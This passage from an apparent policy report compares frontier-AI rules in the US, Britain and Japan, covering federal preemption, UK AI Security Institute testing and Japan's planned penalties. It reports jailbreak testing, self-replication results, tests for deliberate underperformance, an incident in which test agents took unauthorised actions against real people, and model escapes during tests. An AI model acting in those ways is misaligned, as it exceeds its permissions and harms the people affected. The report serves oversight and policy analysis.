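Commerce does not appear to have published its list since then. The list matters to frontier developers because it must include laws that may force them to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, the social network, against a California law that made platforms report how they handled content such as hate speech. California could reply that a report on whether a model helps people make pathogens is closer to a product-safety warning, which courts generally allow states to require.

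The steps for the FTC and FCC look less threatening to the state laws. SB 53 doesn't require a model to alter truthful answers, so the FTC statement would have little bearing on it. The FCC regulates communications, and its power over AI models is doubtful. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 appeals court decision that rejected the FCC's attempt to override two states' restrictions on city-run broadband networks.

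The order also requires the legislative proposal to exempt state laws on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure, and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The order allows other exemptions but doesn't name catastrophic risk as one. These exemptions limit only what the White House may propose to Congress, so they don't protect a child-safety law from a lawsuit or a funding condition.

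### Colorado, New York and the broadband money

xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over a law requiring developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in areas such as employment. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, arguing that the law itself forced companies to discriminate. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department's complaint didn't raise the law's effect on interstate commerce, and its press statement didn't mention the task force.

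The Washington Legal Foundation nevertheless counts the case as the task force's first win. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department joined, the court blocked enforcement three days later, and the state has since replaced the law with a milder one. But Colorado was unusually willing to yield. Its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had already asked Congress to preempt laws like his own state's, according to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. The case is also a poor model for challenging SB 53, because SB 53 has no rules about race, sex or other protected characteristics.

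The clearest threat to a frontier-model law came from two Republican House members, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York. On 19 February they asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to put New York's RAISE Act on the department's list, along with the Colorado law, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. A listing could lead to a lawsuit and cost New York broadband funding, but Commerce has not publicly acted on the request. The RAISE Act still takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted its own law seven months after Trump's order.

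The order threatens funding from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections in areas that lack them. States with listed laws would lose their "non-deployment" money, which is what remains after they pay for the networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the delayed funds at about $20 billion nationwide. The order also tells agencies to consider whether they could require a state to stop enforcing its AI law while it receives other grants.

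Courts allow the federal government to attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear, relate to the programme's purpose and aren't coercive. An agency also needs authority from Congress to impose them. Laying cables in rural California has little to do with publishing AI safety frameworks. The order seems to anticipate this objection, since it requires Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten the broadband programme.

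California has already faced a similar condition on its internet rules. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reported that the state couldn't enforce its internet regulations for 14 years if it accepted a $1.42 billion broadband grant. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that California took the money in November but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on telephone companies' duty to serve everyone in their areas. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the federal agency in charge hadn't changed its position. A comparable condition on SB 53, which isn't part of this dispute, could leave the law in place but make it very expensive to enforce.

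### From a moratorium to a federal minimum

Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. Bullock describes the moratorium as replacing almost all AI-specific state law with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a second failed attempt, in the annual defence bill that December.

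The White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that month that would displace state laws that conflict with its rules. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell proposed having CAISI help agencies develop voluntary practices. The Washington Legal Foundation thinks their bill could displace state law by implication. This seems doubtful, because a court would have to find that Congress had replaced binding state duties with voluntary practices without saying so.

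The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included training a model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office saying that the three state frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would enforce the federal version.

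Bullock argues that the clause would have displaced many other laws, because courts would probably look at a law's effects, as they did in the slaughterhouse case. He expects it would have displaced Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced Idaho's rules for chatbots used by children, if companies could comply only by retraining their models. American Action Forum, which is more sympathetic to the draft, also finds it hard to draw the line between development and deployment, since developers keep fine-tuning models after release.

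The clause in the July FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no expiry date. The text that went to the U.S. House of Representatives would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, their protections for children and control over their own purchasing.

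The bill doesn't define "new". It could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state creates after the bill becomes law. The first reading is more likely, because the clause would stop states from enforcing, as well as adopting, laws that impose new duties.

The July clause expressly prohibits state requirements for disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, but not a duty of reasonable care like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. A state might therefore lose the power to require a short public report but still be able to impose a stricter duty of care. Developers would probably argue that such a duty obstructed the federal scheme.

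In November, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline from Sara Jacobs and her colleagues both proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in force. Developers could still challenge a state rule that made it impossible to obey federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about airbags, the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving state law doesn't rule out such a challenge.

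### What would remain of SB 53

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The three federal texts would treat those duties differently.

| SB 53 duty | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Survives |
| Follow that framework | Probably displaced for three years | Unclear | Survives |
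| Publish a report on each new model | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Survives |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Probably displaced for three years | Displaced | Survives |
| Report critical safety incidents | Unclear for released models | Displaced | Survives |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Unclear | Unclear | Survives |
| Protect whistleblowers | Unclear | Survives | Survives |

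The June column is marked uncertain for duties that apply after release or have little to do with building a model. The sponsors also wanted to replace the state whistleblower rules, but a ban on punishing employees doesn't fit naturally into the draft's definition of development. The July bill has no whistleblower protections of its own, but it leaves the state rules in place.

Under the July bill, it is less clear whether California could still penalise a developer for ignoring its own framework. The clause covers disclosing a safety policy, which is different from following one. A court might let California enforce the duty to follow a framework, or decide that this duty made no sense without the duty to publish one. Even if SB 53's ban on false statements no longer applied, the state could still use its general consumer-protection law against a company that lied to customers.

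The July bill could also leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to require a framework that day, while the federal duty might not begin until 1 March 2028.

The bill could also interfere with AB 1, which would lower California's compute threshold to 10^25 operations. The July clause prohibits state incident-reporting rules for any "AI model", including models below the federal threshold of 10^26. A developer whose model fell between the two thresholds might then have no duty to report an incident to either government. The clauses on disclosure and audits are more ambiguous, because they depend on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which refers only to frontier models.

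### One national rule or the state laws

The case for a national rule is stronger for frontier models than for most uses of AI. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and a pathogen made with its help could spread across state borders. Thierer notes that Congress has preempted state rules in aviation, railways, and food and drug safety. Bullock argues that the Commerce Department has far more capacity than any state to write and administer complex rules. Illinois can require an annual audit, for example, but its statute doesn't expressly authorize any agency to set detailed standards for one.

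The usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is less persuasive for frontier models. Trump's order warns that start-ups could face 50 sets of rules, but only three states have frontier-model laws. The transparency provisions in those laws are nearly identical, and the heaviest duties apply only to large developers. The complaint would be stronger if ten more states each wrote their own definition of a reportable incident.

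Opponents of preemption fear losing the only binding American rules written for frontier models before anything equally strong replaces them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock worries most that preemption would block future state laws. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI rules, so a broad ban could lock in the safeguards of 2026 while models keep improving. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, even Anthropic, which would deal with fewer regulators under a single national rule, has said that courts should resolve ambiguities in favour of the states.

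Bullock would accept Congress replacing the state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with stronger federal ones if it left other state laws in place. The July bill comes close to this, but its preemption clause should take effect only when the federal duties do, and it shouldn't stop states from regulating models that federal law leaves out. The November revision avoids both problems but offers companies less in return, since they would answer to both a federal regulator and the states.

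Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the Democrats' midterm victory, although the new Congress could produce a federal standard. To win Republican support for one, Democrats could offer to keep the state laws only until the Commerce Department completes its first round of audits, after which the federal standard would override the state rules it duplicates.

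## The United Kingdom: government testing and the question of a statute

Britain has no law on frontier models. Existing regulators deal with the uses of AI, and the AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests the most capable models when their developers agree. The institute can advise a company to fix a problem but can't order a fix or delay a release. The Labour government promised binding rules in 2024 but had not introduced a bill by December 2026. In September, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, and took weeks to reverse the request.

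### Regulators for uses, an institute for models

In a parliamentary answer in April 2026, Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, said the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. For example, the medicines regulator covers medical devices that use AI, and the Information Commissioner covers the misuse of personal data. Neither has the job of testing a new general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities.

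The institute does this, but only to gather evidence and give advice. Its budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) says it has more than a hundred technical experts. The latest Budget added £500 million, split between testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

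### A test from start to finish

The institute can test a developer's model before release only if the developer agrees. Some companies have standing partnerships with the institute, including Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft.

The two sides also have to agree on how much the testers can see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends standard names for the levels of access. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the answers, white-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. The AI Security Institute often needs a version with some safety filters switched off, because testers can't tell whether a model is able to hack a computer if it refuses to try.

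The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes the main tests:

- **Cyber:** The model solves hacking puzzles that a computer can mark, and tries to attack a simulated network.
- **Chemistry and biology:** It answers two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, writes laboratory protocols and helps with experiments that have gone wrong.
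- **Autonomy and loss of control:** It attempts simplified versions of AI research and of copying itself to other computers. Testers also check whether it can deliberately do badly on a test.
- **Safeguards:** Specialists try to jailbreak the model.

The testers usually run each task ten times, because a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. For some risks they also test how people perform with a model's help, for example by comparing novices who use a model with novices who have only the internet.

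If, in the fifth week, the testers find a prompt that gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, they tell the developer and suggest fixes. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter or release the model unchanged. If the developer disagrees with the institute about how serious a weakness is, the developer's view prevails. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through this kind of testing.

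The public may never hear about the dispute. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The institute has since published some evaluations of named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret. The trends report combines results from many models and doesn't rank developers, so a hospital choosing between two models can't use it to find out which is safer.

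The tests can themselves cause harm. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a cyber test. The institute's *Incident Report* says that testers had given AI agents open internet access and run the same challenge 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. The episode resembles the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, so any law on containing models during tests should also cover government testers.

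### What the tests have found

The trends report covers models released up to October 2025 and draws on tests of more than 30 systems. No later edition appears to have come out.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10 per cent solved in early 2024 | 50 per cent in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5 per cent in late 2023 | Over 40 per cent in mid-2025 |
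| Simplified self-replication | 5 per cent in 2023 | 60 per cent in 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | About 40 per cent worse in 2022 | Up to 60 per cent better in 2025 |

In 2025 the AI Security Institute also tested the first model that could complete some cyber tasks normally requiring more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, if models could complete a one-hour task in mid-2025, they could complete a task of almost five hours by the end of 2026. This estimate is probably too low, because the institute said in spring 2026 that the length was doubling faster than before. By then, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

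The biology results are harder to translate into danger. Novices who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as novices who used only the internet. Their success rate was less than 4.7 times as high, because odds and rates are different measures. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the other group would have. Writing a workable plan is also easier than carrying it out, although scientists confirmed in a laboratory that some of the protocols written by models would work.

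The findings on safeguards were more encouraging, although the institute's testers found a way past those of every system they examined. Computer Weekly reports that, over successive generations of models, the institute's experts went from needing minutes to needing several hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. For some kinds of request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.

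Stronger safeguards on closed models don't help much if an attacker can download a similar open model and retrain it. The AI Security Institute later found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An early warning from the institute could therefore give hospitals and banks about half a year to repair their systems before attackers have an open model of similar ability.

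By November 2026 the institute was more worried about control. It wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It called this conclusion highly uncertain, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. It also warned in the letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

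### The promised bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. When the government set out its legislative plans in the King's Speech that July, it committed to seeking suitable legislation but named no bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, as the campaign group ControlAI notes. Since many companies had already promised to test their models and publish safety frameworks, this would mainly have stopped them from abandoning those promises.

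The government went further in its reply to a parliamentary committee's report on AI. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes how the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for developers, and promised to give the institute a basis in statute. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that the bill was delayed further because Kyle wanted a broader one that also dealt with copyright.

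Each reason made some sense. The institute could have lost its access to American models if a British law had annoyed the US government, and AI companies and artists were still fighting over copyright. But combining safety with copyright delayed the safety rules until the much harder copyright dispute could be settled. The government does not appear to have published either the promised consultation or a frontier bill since.

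A minister also told a committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that "static forms of regulation" may not be the best fit for where AI is going. This is a good objection to writing particular tests into a statute, but not to a simple power to see a model before its release. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes a narrow bill that would leave thresholds, tests and the details of model access to be decided later.

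Pressure for a law grew in autumn 2026. On 12 October Narayan promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Muncaster reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) that the government was planning smaller changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The same day, the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements and wanted to develop shared technical standards with the industry.

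The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was less willing to wait. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the British arrangements. The government has no legal right to see a model and no power to halt its release, and developers have no duty to report incidents. The committee also found weak protection for whistleblowers and too little independent checking of companies' claims or control over models that developers use internally. It called for a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside more specific rules.

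European or Californian law already covers most of these gaps at least partly. The same developers have to assess their models and report incidents under EU law, so a British law that accepted the same documents would add little work. A power to halt releases would be more contentious, and the government would need officials who could use it competently.

Burnham adopted several of the committee's themes on 30 November. He called for human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts doing these checks might work inside AI companies. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He plans to seek an international agreement through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

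His office's announcement named only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would strengthen security rules for services such as energy and water, extend them to data centres and require the organisations covered to report serious attacks within 24 hours. An electricity company would have to report a serious attack carried out with an AI model, but the bill would not require the model's developer to test the model or show it to the institute before releasing it.

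### Whether a law would get better access

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement argue that companies share more with a trusted research body than they would with a regulator. They say a developer that wants the AI Security Institute's help can lend it a model with fewer safeguards and let engineers explain how the model works, but might give a regulator only what the law requires and have lawyers answer every question if it feared a fine. For this reason, the Tony Blair Institute opposes turning the AI Security Institute into a regulator, while ControlAI wants it to have enforcement powers.

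The institute's results support part of this argument. It has tested dozens of models, and a minister told Parliament in May 2026 that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, including with Anthropic on Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. But "engaged" could mean anything from a short briefing to weeks of testing.

In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs were concerned about claims that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite the companies' promises at the Bletchley summit. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested before release.

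METR, an American testing group, did get access to the model for ten business days and could see its written reasoning (METR, 2026). It assessed how well the model could do AI research, so its work didn't replace the institute's tests of hacking or biology.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched two days earlier (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported that the administration had reversed its position by 11 October (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing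 of AI models*, 2026). Developers may now share models with Britain early, but they still don't have to.

A British statute would have helped with some of these models. If it had required developers to give the institute access before offering a model in Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that they were legally obliged to give that access. They might instead have delayed their British launches. The statute would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic at first offered the model only to American organisations. The statute also couldn't have overridden a binding American export order like the one in June.

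The European Commission already has a legal right to the same access as a developer's own employees, though it has not publicly used that right. This has weakened the claim that a law can't compel deep testing. A law can't make engineers helpful, but companies could still cooperate beyond the legal minimum. The institute could also have a right to evidence without becoming a regulator. Britain's air accident investigators can demand evidence by law, while a separate authority regulates the airlines.

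The government could therefore pass a short law giving the institute the right to test models before they are released in Britain, and leave decisions about fines or suspensions to another body. Until then, it could publish a list of the frontier models on sale in Britain, showing which ones the institute tested before release and how many days it had to test each one.

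## Japan: a promotion law and voluntary reporting

Japan has an AI statute, which Britain lacks, but the government can't fine a frontier developer under it. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 created a headquarters led by the prime minister, required companies to cooperate with official policy and let officials investigate and advise them. It has no threshold for frontier models. The government found that some companies wouldn't cooperate with its inquiries, and on 27 November 2026 it outlined a bill that would require safety measures from providers of highly capable AI and penalise those that disobeyed orders. The government has not yet submitted the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, and the 2025 duties still apply unchanged.

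### A law written to promote AI

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives its purpose as improving citizens' lives and developing the economy by promoting AI research and use. Figures in 内閣府's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of Cabinet Office slides, help explain the economic motive. Real wages per person rose about 3 per cent in Japan over 30 years, compared with about 50 per cent in the United States. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population fell by about a fifth.

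The prime minister chairs the AI Strategic Headquarters, with the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies and every other minister as a member. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for the Cabinet to approve. The Cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025, according to Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*. Timewell, a Japanese company that writes about AI policy, puts the plan's AI investment at more than ¥1 trillion. Six months later, the government published a draft revision with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft called for closer work with foreign agencies and developers to prevent misuse.

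Under Article 7 of the Act, companies that develop or provide AI products "must cooperate" with government measures. The Act doesn't define cooperation or attach a penalty to refusing it. If an official asked a developer for the results of its tests for bioweapons risks, the developer could refuse without risking a fine under the Act.

Article 16 requires the government to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which its misuse has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. This wording suits deepfakes better than catastrophes, because a deepfake has already infringed its victim's rights, while a model that could help attackers shut down a power grid may not have harmed anyone yet. Chambers writes that officials can also publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. The Act does not expressly give them this power, so they would have to rely on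 its general reference to "other necessary measures".

An expert panel had recommended this light approach in December 2024. According to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024), the panel warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation, and wanted legal rules only where the government couldn't expect companies to act voluntarily. But it also wanted a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information. The government's AI strategy council, AI戦略会議, planned to leave the use of AI in essential services to each industry's existing laws.

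### What happened when Tokyo asked X to act

In January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people on X. The Cabinet Office asked X to address the problem and report how it planned to do so, according to Bernama's *JAPAN CALLS ON X TO TAKE MEASURES AGAINST AI-GENERATED SEXUALISED IMAGES* (2026). Officials kept formal guidance under the AI Promotion Act as a further option. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, said X had not replied. She promised to examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing improved, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

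Two days before Onoda spoke, xAI had said it was changing Grok to stop users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The change is hard to attribute to Japan's request, because Britain, Canada and Malaysia had also raised the problem. The Cabinet Office does not appear to have issued formal guidance to X afterwards or published an account of how the case ended. French prosecutors, by contrast, searched X's offices the following month.

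The Japanese government had made a similar request to OpenAI in 2025, when the company's video generator, Sora, was producing clips that closely resembled Japanese anime. But in November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group on reforming the law disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. The news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) notes that the group did not identify the companies or the inquiries, so the public can't tell whether a frontier developer was among them.

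### Guidelines and the AI Safety Institute

Japan's most detailed expectations of companies are in guidelines. The Cabinet Office (2026) wrote its guideline under Article 13 of the Act for a broad audience that includes local governments and citizens, whom it encourages to learn enough about AI to use it appropriately. The AI Guidelines for Business, from the economy and communications ministries, are more useful to a company because they recommend different practices for developers, providers and business users. Timewell reports that version 1.2, from 31 March 2026, has 42 pages of main text and 185 of annexes, and is the first to deal explicitly with AI agents and with physical AI, such as robots.

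Companies don't have to follow these guidelines, but a bank that buys a chatbot could write parts of them into the contract and then sue the supplier if it ignored them. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes another set of non-binding rules, then in draft, which urge generative-AI companies to disclose how they collect training data.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in February 2024, evaluates models and has written guides to safety testing. It took part in the same Singapore-led language tests as France's INESIA. A developer that tests its filters mainly in English may not notice that a forbidden request gets through in Japanese, so a Japanese tester can find failures that British and American institutes might miss.

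The institute has no legal right to test a foreign company's model. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with it in October 2025, but it covered evaluation methods and didn't require Anthropic to hand over each new model. That December, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party still treated testing before release as a goal. Its *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (自由民主党, 2025) proposed that the world's developers commission the institute to test frontier models before announcing them. The party used Britain's institute as its benchmark and expected the Japanese one to rely at first on other public bodies and private organisations.

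According to Timewell, the basic plan aims to expand the institute towards 200 staff. More testers would help, but under the party's proposal, a developer could still decide whether to commission a test and how much of the model to show them.

### The Hiroshima Process

Japan has had more influence abroad through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October, the G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing for risks before and after release, reporting publicly on a system's capabilities and limits, protecting model weights, and developing ways for people to recognise AI-generated content. The code sets no compute threshold and no limit on acceptable risk.

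Companies had no common way to show that they were following the code until February 2025, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't verify them.

Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC and SoftBank. Meta and xAI did not file. The OECD analysed the reports that September and found that large technology companies generally had more developed risk-management methods than smaller organisations. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still at an early stage. Many companies described adversarial testing, but they assessed risks differently, which makes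 their answers hard to compare.

The reports also describe companies' general practices rather than particular models. A developer can explain how it usually tests for biological risks without disclosing its newest model's results. The public therefore learns more about whether a new model is safe from a good system card, though a Hiroshima report may show how the company makes its decisions.

### Whether reputation is enough

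Japanese ministries have long used administrative guidance, in which officials ask a company to change its conduct without ordering it to. Companies often comply because they will need the ministry's goodwill later. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating a company badly because it declined such a request, but a bank that deals with its regulator every week has good reason not to rely on this protection. Guidance also lets a ministry ask for a new safeguard within days of discovering a problem, while changing the law may take a year.

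This method is less likely to work on a developer in San Francisco that needs no licence from a Japanese ministry. The duty to cooperate has no exception for foreign companies, but they can't be fined for ignoring it. They could lose customers, but X, which reportedly has tens of millions of users in Japan, had still not answered the Cabinet Office when Onoda spoke. Companies risk little damage to their reputations if officials keep the names of uncooperative ones secret, as the working group did.

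Foreign developers may be readier to cooperate when they have something to gain. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave evidence to the working group on 11 November, when it was considering what rules they should have to follow. The group's seven members include lawyers, academics and an AI company's chief executive. At their first meeting, members said that Article 16 worked in some respects but not others, and one suggested that it might be time to make some disclosures compulsory. They also worried that if Japan couldn't enforce new rules abroad, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

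### The bill outlined in November 2026

Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) links the planned bill to a rise in cyberattacks that exploit AI. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays a Kyodo news agency report, adds the threat of AI escaping human control. The working group also wants to cover AI's help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks, and would leave other risks to existing laws and guidelines.

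| | AI Promotion Act, in force | Changes outlined in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with duties | Those that develop, provide or use AI in business | Providers of highly capable AI with a certain level of use in Japan |
| Safety measures | No specific duty | Compulsory |
| Incident reports | No specific duty | Compulsory for serious harm |
| Government powers | Investigate, guide and advise | Also demand reports, recommend measures and issue orders |
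| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or disobeying orders |

If criminals used a chatbot to shut down a Japanese port, the provider would have to report the incident, and the government could demand more information. The government might then recommend that the provider check the identity of anyone using the model's hacking functions. If the provider refused, the government could order it to do so and seek a penalty if it disobeyed. But the provider would face no penalty for having had poor safeguards when the attack happened. The working group calls a penalty for disobeying an order "indirect" and considers it inappropriate to punish the development or use of AI directly.

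*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the maximum fine would be ¥100 million, about $628,000. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much in about eight minutes. The paper also reports prison terms of up to a year for individuals, on-site inspections and an explicit power to name companies. These would probably matter more to a large developer than the fine.

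The companies that gave evidence disagree about how far the law should go. Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also proposed counting Hiroshima reports towards the legal reporting duty. Companies would then not have to describe their general policies twice, but officials would still need a separate report on each serious incident, because a Hiroshima report can't cover incidents that happen after it is submitted.

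Google asked Japan to avoid imposing duties before a model's release and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. This would spare the government reports of minor faults. But under California's similarly narrow definition, officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face. If Japan adopted Google's limit, its government might not learn of a dangerous weakness until the weakness had harmed someone in Japan.

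The outline leaves open how capable a model must be for the law to apply. Members of the working group expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall, and saw a need to measure capabilities as well as compute. They also warned that companies unsure whether the law covered them might hold back. Faisal reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out technical assessments, so it would need access to models, which it can't currently demand.

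It is also unclear whether the duties would cover models that a company is still testing. The outline regulates companies that provide AI services, but the summer's escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests. The bill could cover such cases by requiring a company that already provides a service in Japan to contain its unreleased models too.

Orders will be easiest to enforce against developers with a Japanese subsidiary, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore them. The working group wants to spare Japanese companies that only build another company's model into their products, because it thinks the model's provider should make it safe. That is sensible when the provider obeys Japanese law, but if it doesn't, the government should be able to order the Japanese company to add safeguards or stop using the model. The government plans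 to submit the bill during the 2027 Diet session, which will probably open in January, so it still has time to add this power.

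## Where the duties overlap and where they conflict

A developer that releases one frontier model worldwide has to explain the same risks to several governments. This mostly means extra paperwork, and the developer can nearly always obey them all. Its duties could conflict if the US government forbade it to share something that the European Commission had demanded. The rules differ most on reporting incidents. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights but nobody has yet been harmed, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office within five days but generally has no duty to tell California, New York or Illinois.

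### One release

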